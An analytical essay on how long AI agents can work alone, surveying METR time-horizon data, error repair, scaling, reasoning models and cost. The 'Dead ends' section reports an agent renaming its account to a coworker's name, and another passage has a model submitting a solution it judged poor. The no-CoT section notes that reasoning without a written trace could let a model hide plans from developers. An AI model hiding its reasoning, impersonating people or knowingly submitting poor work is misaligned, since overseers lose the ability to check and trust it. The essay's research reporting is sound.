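*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple probability model to show how much repairing errors could matter. At any moment, a run is clean, contains an error, or has failed for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% survive. In this model, repair raises the number of steps that half the runs survive from 44 to 153, even though a clean run is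 still just as likely to pick up an error at each step.

The researchers' numbers are hypothetical, but the point doesn't depend on them. A model's time horizon may grow because it recovers from more of its mistakes, even if it doesn't make fewer. A test that only scores single steps would miss this improvement.

How often agents recover from errors depends on the setting. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 55% of their errors in a set of mostly desktop tasks and 33% in a set of web tasks. Half of the repairs took no more than two or three steps. Newer models may be better at repairing errors, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors on tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44%.

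Agents that repaired all their errors completed 60% of their tasks. Those that repaired only some completed 18%, no better than the 21% for agents that repaired none. This would make sense if a single remaining error often ruins a task. Easy tasks probably also produce errors that are easier to repair, so repair may not explain the whole difference.

Other measurements are lower. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B later repaired only 19% of its wrong steps. *SecondChance* (2026) starts agents from a point after an error has happened. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered 16% of the time, or 27% when it had a plan to follow. Many of the errors in that test have no known fix, which lowers the score. Some errors didn't need to be fixed, since in one part of the test, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place.

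Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using Claude to trace each failure to its origin. The typical error came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, later evidence contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A sample of failures can't show how often agents catch their mistakes, but it suggests that many of these runs could have gone further without a more accurate model if an agent had acted on the evidence it already had.

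### Steps of unequal difficulty

A 99% success rate per step could mean that an agent fails at random on one step in a hundred, or that it always manages 99 kinds of step and never manages the hundredth. The LessWrong post *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* takes the second view. It models a task as a random draw of subtasks from a large pool, and the hazard rate is the share of the pool that the agent can't yet do. Longer tasks draw more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one the agent can't do.

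Both views lead to $p^n$. METR's repeated runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail, so missing skills must be part of the explanation, and agents won't gain those skills by being more careful. The post's author thinks agents acquire them mainly from relevant training data, and therefore expects years of practice on software to do little to lengthen time horizons in very different work.

LeCun's argument about tokens is also weaker if steps carry unequal risk. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry nearly all the risk, while grammar and context make the rest almost certain. If a 1,000-token answer has ten key tokens, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, it will be right about 60% of the time, the same as if every token had a 0.05% error rate. If an answer ten times as long has only twice as many key tokens, it will be right about 36% of the time. With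 a 0.05% error rate on every token, it would be right less than 1% of the time.

If the number of difficult decisions in agents' work grows more slowly than the number of hours, time horizons could grow faster than error rates fall. This might be true of a long task that mostly repeats the same operation, but it is less likely to be true of debugging, where each fix can bring up an unfamiliar problem. The LessWrong post suggested a more mundane reason why long tasks might seem easier per hour. Understanding the instructions may be about as hard for a short task as for a long one, which would make the short task look riskier for its length.

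### Dead ends

Agents can also get stuck. Wang and colleagues describe one in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It could have looked up the right person, but it never reconsidered whether its message had gone to the right place, so letting it run for longer wouldn't have helped.

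Some actions are also hard or impossible to reverse. Restarting that agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account's original name, and nobody can unsend an email or be sure of recovering a payment. Trying again can also do damage. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which an action succeeded but the confirmation was lost. Simply repeating the action duplicated its effects in 53% of trials.

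An agent's time horizon therefore depends partly on where it works. In the model with three conditions, an agent has a 50% chance of lasting 153 steps if an error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent. If that 5% rises to 20%, the agent has a 50% chance of lasting only 56 steps, even with the same error rate and skill at repair. An agent that can manage a day's programming on a test machine, where it can undo most of its mistakes, may be reliable for much less than a day when it handles a company's payments.

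## Whether general capability explains longer horizons

Models could be making fewer errors because they are improving in general, or because developers train and equip them specifically for long software tasks. If the improvement is general, larger models should have longer time horizons even when developers don't aim for that, and they should also be able to complete longer tasks outside software. Time horizons should grow only on the kinds of tasks developers target if that targeted work is responsible.

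*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, describes an extreme version of each possibility. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models that had only learned to predict text beat specialised programs at many language tasks. But test scores would look about the same in both worlds.

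### Models that pass the same tests

Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence for general improvement than it seems, because METR's tasks take people between a second and 30 hours, and every model does better on the short ones. That pattern would produce a high correlation even if the models had nothing else in common. The correlation shows that mostly the same tasks are hard for different models, but it doesn't show that a model that gets better at maths will also get better at debugging.

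In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. A model's rank in maths therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as another coding test would. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from a long period, such as METR's time horizons, will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

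### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also merges benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which is close to item response theory but uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common. The fit doesn't use release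 dates, training compute or task lengths.

Ho and colleagues then looked at the models that METR had also tested. They used about 60% of them to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the other 40% to check it. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.85, which means that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. With time horizons in minutes, the line is

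$$h = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

The time horizon doubles whenever $C$ rises by about 0.19. The public version of the index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

The formula gives these results for some of the models that METR tested:

| Model | Capability | Time horizon by the formula | METR's measurement |
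|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 92 or 110 minutes, depending on the source |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well than the general index. The $R^2$ was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the median was 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, had a negative $R^2$, meaning its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average for every model. If time horizons depended mainly on training for software work, a software test should predict them better than a general index. But some of these comparisons involve very few models, and the index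 includes several coding tests, so it partly measures software ability too.

### Predicting agents from general scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of predicting how well newer models would do on a benchmark. The researchers divided 38 models into four groups by release date, then used the earlier groups to predict each later group's scores on six benchmarks. The four predictors they tried included a combined score from the other five benchmarks and the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

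| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Combined score on other benchmarks | 6.8 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 points |
| Training compute | 10.2 points |
| Release date | 14.6 points |

General ability was therefore a better predictor than release date, which suggests that the correlations don't just reflect newer models being better. Release date probably did badly because companies release small and large models at the same time, and the small ones tend to do worse at everything. However, none of the six benchmarks tests agents.

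For agents, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple scaffold and fitted a curve from Chatbot Arena ratings to success rates. They forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold and 87% in the best public ones. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the best score was about 75%, according to tdo, which is roughly in line with the higher forecast. This is weak evidence about general ability, because the researchers first extrapolated the ratings from release dates. Forecasting success rates directly from dates might have worked about as well.

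### Why a shared trend can't settle the question

Between 2019 and 2025, training compute, benchmark scores, training for agent work and time horizons all increased. Things that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated whether or not one causes another. For example, a model's release date also predicts its time horizon well, though the date doesn't make the model capable. We would therefore expect an $R^2$ of 0.85 whether the link between general capability and time horizon is deep or contingent.

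A close fit doesn't guarantee a precise forecast either. In April 2026, before METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used general capability scores to predict that the model's time horizon would be 16 hours. The fit to 14 reasoning models had an $R^2$ of 0.977. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by AB Statistical Consulting, predicted 40 hours using Anthropic's own version of the index, which fitted the time horizons of Anthropic's models with an $R^2$ above 0.99. METR added the model to its results in May, but its measurements above 16 hours are too unreliable to determine which forecast was closer.

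Changes in speed are a little more informative, since two trends are less likely to change speed at the same time by chance. According to Ho and colleagues, capability began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, and METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. But Lewis points out that a flaw shared by both measures could have caused both changes.

Targeted training could also have caused them. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI reports that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and maths. AI companies had deliberately trained their models in these fields, where a program can check the answers. WeirdML, a test that gives models no external tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

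Researchers have to hold something constant to separate the explanations. They can compare models of different sizes with the same training, the same model with different tools, or models from different companies released at about the same time.

### Larger models with the same training

Fogelson and colleagues explain why more training compute should lengthen time horizons even if nobody trains the model to be an agent. A model's loss, or its error in predicting text, falls as a power of its training compute:

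$$L = AC^{-\alpha}$$

In this formula, $C$ is the training compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $L$ is the part of the loss that a better model could still remove. The model produces the right token with a probability of roughly $e^{-L}$, so it gets a step of $T$ tokens right with a probability of $e^{-LT}$. When errors are rare, the error rate per step is about $LT$. By the compounding formula, the number of steps the model can complete half the time is then

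$$n \approx \frac{0.69}{LT} = \frac{0.69}{AT}\,C^{\alpha}$$

Multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies $n$ by a fixed factor, so if developers increase compute exponentially, the time horizon will also grow exponentially.

This argument explains the shape of the trend much better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues use a standard estimate of $\alpha$ to calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Doubling the time horizon should also take about 90 times as much.

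Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a much larger effect. They compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. The time horizon rose roughly in proportion to compute to the power of 0.454, so doubling it took only 4.6 times as much compute.

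The researchers fitted a single slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. This slope explained 91% of the variation within each set of results. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%.

Comparing model sizes within a family is a good way to isolate the effect of scale, but much of the data doesn't come from METR's tasks. Whitfill and colleagues ran only the Llama models on them, and less carefully than METR normally does. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks, including GPQA. Larger Qwen models do better on those benchmarks, which is only indirect evidence that they can complete longer software tasks.

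As a rough check, we can use Ho and colleagues' measurements of how capability rises with training compute in three generations of Llama. Converting their results with the formula for time horizons implies that the time horizon grows as training compute raised to a power between 0.44 and 0.74, with the lowest value for Llama 3.1. The conversion already assumes that general capability determines the time horizon, so this isn't independent support. But all of these powers are far above the value of about 0.15 that Fogelson and colleagues' calculation implies. The gap may arise because the errors that ruin tasks fall faster than ordinary prediction errors, or because larger models are better at repairing their mistakes, which the compounding formula ignores.

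Even if time horizons scale with compute to the power of 0.454, compute leaves much of their growth unexplained. For time horizons to double every seven months, compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year, but training compute has grown only about fourfold. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to algorithmic progress, which they estimate is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.5 each year (95% confidence interval about 2 to 37). They calculated this figure by subtraction, so it includes everything that compute doesn't explain. That could be improvements that help with all tasks, or training aimed at long software tasks.

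### The same model with different tools

A good scaffold can greatly raise a model's score on a single benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, and 62% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Scaffolds like the second often have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again, and may also let the model do more computation. Someone who saw only the two scores might think the model itself had improved.

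METR's time horizons seem to be much less sensitive to the scaffold. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares METR's own scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the coding products the two companies built for their models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

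Neither product clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which isn't low enough to show that Codex is worse. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its budget to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

Failures in Codex and Claude Code suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic designed these products for use with a person present. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

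METR tested only two models, and GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 does. The METR researcher who ran the comparison doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon. The result suggests that once a model has a competent scaffold, a more elaborate one adds little on varied tasks, where prompts for one kind of problem are less useful. It doesn't mean that scaffolds are unimportant, since all four gave the models the tools they needed.

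The growth up to early 2025 must have come mainly from the models, including any training they had in using tools, rather than from better scaffolds. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most of the models in its original series in the same scaffold, with slight changes for o1 and its preview version.

### Training for agent work

Companies seem to have different priorities, and these affect their models' scores. When Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark results, one dimension, general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. The next largest pattern was only borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at vision and advanced maths. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because the top five were all Claude models. Epoch AI's writer takes this as weak evidence for a contingent world,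 because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't also become exceptional at maths.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that nearly every generation of Claude has done better on software tests than its general score would predict. Claude's shortfall in maths has been shrinking, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it is less than one point on the index.

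Claude models also tend to have longer time horizons than their general scores predict. By Ho and colleagues' formula, o3's time horizon should be about 2.5 times that of Claude Opus 4, which came out a month later, but tdo reports an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes for both. In December 2025, Epoch AI used its index to predict time horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*. METR measured 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5, nearly twice the prediction.

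The result for Opus 4.5 could still be chance, since METR's confidence interval starts at 1 hour 49 minutes. The model also, oddly, passed only a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours but about half of those that take 4 to 16, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. There were so few long tasks that a slightly different selection might have brought the measurement closer to the prediction. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was also well above the formula's result, and chance is a less likely explanation for three discrepancies in the same direction than for one.

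Specialisation doesn't always have a visible effect. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, came out in November 2025, three months after GPT-5. METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and considered this in line with the existing trend.

In these comparisons, a company's emphasis on coding seems to change the time horizon by a factor of up to about 2.5, which is small next to the 25-fold growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But all the leading companies train their models on software tasks, so the comparisons show only the effect of differences in emphasis. If such training lengthened every company's time horizon tenfold, that gain wouldn't show up.

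The evidence that general improvement lengthened time horizons is stronger for the growth from seconds to minutes, before 2024, than for the later growth from minutes to hours. Time horizons grew about 135-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 came out before people had much experience running models as agents. Companies trained their models on code in those years, but training on long agent tasks is unlikely to have caused the growth.

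The way models fail also changed as they took on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. Poor planning and reasoning mistakes were about as common in o1's failures as in GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. An agent needs to be able to give up on a failed approach, which a model might learn from practice on agent tasks or from getting better at reasoning in general.

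In a more direct experiment, a developer would train one copy of a model on long software tasks and give another copy the same amount of training in something else, such as maths. The developer would then run both in the same scaffold on tasks neither had seen. If the copy trained in maths gained nearly as much, targeted training on software couldn't be the main explanation. Only a few companies could do this with the most capable models.

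Epoch AI suggests that outsiders could find a benchmark for an unusual skill and test whether scores on it rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

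## What reasoning models added

Time horizons grew slowly for about a year after GPT-4 came out. Growth sped up in the second half of 2024, around the time OpenAI released o1-preview. METR measured a time horizon of about 20 minutes for o1-preview and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

Reasoning models are trained differently from GPT-4, write more before they act, and use more computation on each task. These changes arrived together, while companies were also building larger models and training them for agent work. It is therefore hard to say how much reasoning contributed to the increase in how long models can work alone.

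### Training on answers a program can check

GPT-4 was also trained with some reinforcement learning, but the scores came from people's ratings of its answers. Raters are slow, and they may prefer an answer that looks right over one that is right. For reasoning models, companies use problems that a program can mark, such as maths questions with known answers and coding tasks with tests.

The model makes many attempts at each problem. One common version of the training compares each attempt with the average for the same problem:

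$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all attempts. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the model gets two attempts out of eight right, the average is 0.25, so $A_i$ is +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It can learn only from problems it solves some of the time, so developers have to supply harder ones as it improves.

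Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. If attempts are right more often when the model checks its work, or drops a failing approach and tries another, the training will reinforce those habits. A model might not pick them up from ordinary text, because textbooks and published code usually contain the finished solution without the false starts.

Companies can train agents in the same way. Each attempt is then a whole run in a scaffold, and its score might depend on whether the final program passes its tests. Training on longer tasks is more expensive because each attempt takes more computation but may still produce only one score.

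Software suits this training unusually well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin points out that programs give frequent feedback on whether they work, that companies can sell coding models to well-paid programmers, and that the same models speed up the companies' own research.

### More calculation for harder problems

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes. For a model with $N$ parameters that writes $T$ tokens, a standard approximation is

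$$\text{FLOP} \approx 2NT$$

A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to write a ten-token answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a thousand times as large. A model that has to answer immediately can't use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one with an answer of the same length.

The written reasoning also stores intermediate results that the model can use in later steps. GPT-3 often failed to carry a one when it had to add numbers without writing out its working. GPT-4 could write out its working if a user asked, but it hadn't had the long trial-and-error training that teaches a reasoning model which kinds of working lead to right answers.

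Reasoning before acting should help an agent in several ways. The agent can compare plans and reject a bad one before changing any files. When a command fails, it can consider several possible causes instead of running the command again. Before submitting its work, it can check the result against the instructions.

### How the failures changed

The comparison of failed runs by Kwa and colleagues shows some of these differences. They sorted random samples from o1 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by main cause of failure:

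| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The fall in repeated actions is too large to plausibly be sampling noise, and it is what we'd expect if o1 had learned to try something else when an approach failed. But reasoning may not be the only cause, since o1 was a year newer than this version of GPT-4 and differed from it in other ways.

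The increase in giving up is less clear. Each failed run is counted under only one cause, so when one cause's share falls, the combined share of the others rises. Among failures that didn't end in repetition, GPT-4 gave up in 8 of 19 (42%) and o1 in 16 of 30 (53%). With samples this small, that difference could easily be chance.

Because o1 succeeded at more tasks than GPT-4, its failures came on harder ones. An agent that used to get stuck in a loop ten minutes into a task may now get past that point and give up an hour later. The table therefore doesn't show that o1 gave up more often overall, or that it was no better at planning or reasoning, even though the two models made similar numbers of planning and reasoning mistakes. After reading the runs, Kwa and colleagues thought the newer models had become much better at logical reasoning, using tools and adapting to mistakes.

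### From 20 minutes to five hours

METR has measured the main reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 on both TH1 and TH1.1. The table gives their time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals where METR included them in its comparison of the two collections.

| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 19 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
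| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

These figures predate a correction that lowered Opus 4.5's time horizon on TH1.1 to 293 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction.

From o1-preview to Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 13-fold on TH1 and 17-fold on TH1.1 in a little over 14 months. Most neighbouring models have overlapping intervals, but those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 don't overlap on either collection, so models clearly improved a lot during 2025.

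It is much harder to say which release brought the most progress. On TH1, GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.5 times o3's, and Opus 4.5's was 2.1 times GPT-5's. On TH1.1, the first ratio was 1.8 and the second was 1.5, so GPT-5 made the larger gain. Wiblin recalls that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop and programmers saw Opus 4.5 as a breakthrough, but only the TH1 results could be taken to support that view.

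The early part of this growth didn't depend entirely on reasoning models. Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, a month after o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Sonnet wasn't a reasoning model, but METR measured its time horizon at 30 minutes on TH1 and 20 minutes on TH1.1, slightly longer than o1-preview's on both.

DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because the Chinese company made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of its model V3, mostly with reinforcement learning. On TH1, V3 had a time horizon of 18 minutes and the May 2025 version of R1 had a time horizon of 32 minutes, which suggests that the extra training raised the time horizon by a factor of about 1.8. OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1 was larger, from 9 minutes to 41 on TH1, but o1 may have had other improvements. The estimates in both comparisons have wide error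 margins, and DeepSeek may have been less good at this kind of training than OpenAI.

### Answering without written reasoning

Another way to separate a model from its written reasoning is to make it answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). In December 2025, ryan_greenblatt did this with a set of easy maths problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. A forward pass is one run of calculation through the network, which produces one token. The aim was to measure how much reasoning a model can do without leaving a written record, since a model that can reason this way could more easily hide a plan from its developers.

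The test used METR's method of fitting a curve to successes and failures, but a language model estimated how long each problem would take a person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the time horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, is more than 80 times as long as its time horizon on short maths problems without reasoning. This ratio doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone, because the two tests cover different kinds of work. However good an agent is at mental arithmetic, it also can't do a software task in one step, because it has to run commands and read the results.

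The growth rates are somewhat easier to compare, since a constant error in the human times wouldn't affect them. A doubling time of nine months means growth of 2.5 times a year. On METR's TH1.1 tasks, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which means growth of nearly seven times a year. If answering without reasoning had improved at the same rate on software as on maths, that improvement would account for a little under half of the doublings on METR's tasks. Written reasoning, tool use and practice at long tasks would have to account for the rest.

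This is only a rough guide, because nobody has shown that the two rates would match. The remaining half also doesn't measure reasoning alone, because reinforcement learning changes the whole model and may improve the answers it gives without reasoning. A better underlying model probably gets more out of its reasoning too, so the two contributions don't simply add up. The maths test does show that models were improving steadily even without a chain of thought, so reasoning wasn't responsible for all the progress.

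### Whether longer horizons cost more

Reasoning models write far more than earlier models did. According to Wiblin, their chains of thought have become hundreds or thousands of times longer over several years. Companies might therefore have achieved longer time horizons by spending more on each run. If so, a model could become able to do a task long before using it for that task was worth the cost.

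In December 2025, Toby Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI models from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon rises with the budget per task. He divided the budget by the time horizon and compared the result with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3.

Hourly costs were much higher near the models' full time horizons, where extra spending brought little improvement. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a time horizon of 45 minutes but $120 an hour at two hours. For o3, the cost was $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, so Ord worried that METR's trend partly reflected rising spending. However, he had data on only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price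 of o1, which was unusually expensive.

Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. Woodruff estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens it used. For tasks close to a model's 50% time horizon, successful runs typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and this percentage hadn't risen as models improved.

The two analyses differ so much because they define the cost of a task differently. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But under Ord's method, GPT-5's time horizon reached that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, including much longer ones, and some of GPT-5's successes on those were expensive. With a lower budget, those successes would have counted as failures and lowered the curve.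 In effect, Ord divided the cost of a task of about four hours by a time horizon of about an hour and a half.

Woodruff's figure is the better guide to what an employer would pay for a typical success, while Ord's is a guide to how much a tester must be prepared to spend on a single task to obtain METR's published time horizon. Woodruff's main figure leaves out failed runs, which can be expensive with reasoning models. If failures cost as much as successes, a 50% success rate would double the cost per success to about 6% of what a person would cost. That would still be low, although someone also has to check which runs succeeded.

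Woodruff also tested more directly how spending affected growth, by counting a run as a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of what a human would cost. Even when the limit was 1/32 of the cost of a human, time horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months, much as they did without a limit. This is strong evidence that rising costs relative to human labour weren't driving the trend, at least on METR's tasks.

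The dollar cost of a single run has still risen because the tasks are longer. At 3% of $120 an hour, a 20-minute task would cost about $1.20 and a five-hour task $18. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across benchmarks in several fields in *The Price of Progress*. The price of reaching a given score fell very quickly, but much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models.

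In January 2026 Wiblin argued that more than half of the improvement in 2025 might have come from using more computation on each question, but by July he had largely abandoned this view, citing Redwood's analysis. If models cost 3% of what people do, a company could spend about 30 times as much on an important task before the model cost as much as a person. The extra spending might lengthen time horizons further, but only once, and METR found that quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely helped Opus 4.5.

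### The predicted slowdown

In early 2026 some forecasters argued that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 would be temporary. Time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The forecasters attributed the difference to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which had started as a tiny part of training.

Suppose that reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training compute, and that its total training compute quadruples every year. By raising the share to 10%, the company can use 40 times as much compute for reinforcement learning after one year. If it raises the share tenfold again the next year, reinforcement learning will take up all its training compute. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total, fourfold a year.

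The forecasters expected this limit to take effect in 2026 or 2027, after which time horizons would again double about every seven months. Two years of tenfold annual growth would still leave time horizons about nine times as long as the older trend would have, equivalent to nearly two extra years of progress at the older rate.

The 80% time horizons provided some evidence for this. On TH1.1 they rose from about a minute for GPT-4o to 24 minutes for o3, released 11 months later, but only to 42 minutes for Opus 4.5, seven months after that. This looks like a burst of progress from the first large increases in reinforcement learning, followed by slower growth. But 80% time horizons are sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview's was just over three hours. METR's correction may account for part of that rise, though probably not most of it.

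Earlier results had also raised doubts about how much reinforcement learning could do. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonably good arguments that scaling it up would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, but its time horizon on TH1 was only a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. If reinforcement learning had contributed less than the forecasters assumed, reaching its limit would also slow progress less.

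The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. They used the new TH2 tasks, and earlier changes of tasks had altered both time horizons and growth rates, so the comparison with TH1.1 isn't exact. A cruder calculation gives slower growth. Time horizons rose about 5.5 times in a year, from Opus 4.5's corrected 293 minutes to 27 hours for the best public models. With a seven-month doubling time, they would have risen only 3.3 times, to about 16 hours.

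This counts against a predicted slowdown in 2026, but not necessarily against the reasoning behind that prediction. Other sources of progress, such as larger models, may have made up for slower gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's capability index showed about six months of progress in three months when Mythos Preview arrived. Wiblin thinks this was because Anthropic had trained a much larger model from scratch, rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessors. Over the following two months, progress returned to its earlier rate.

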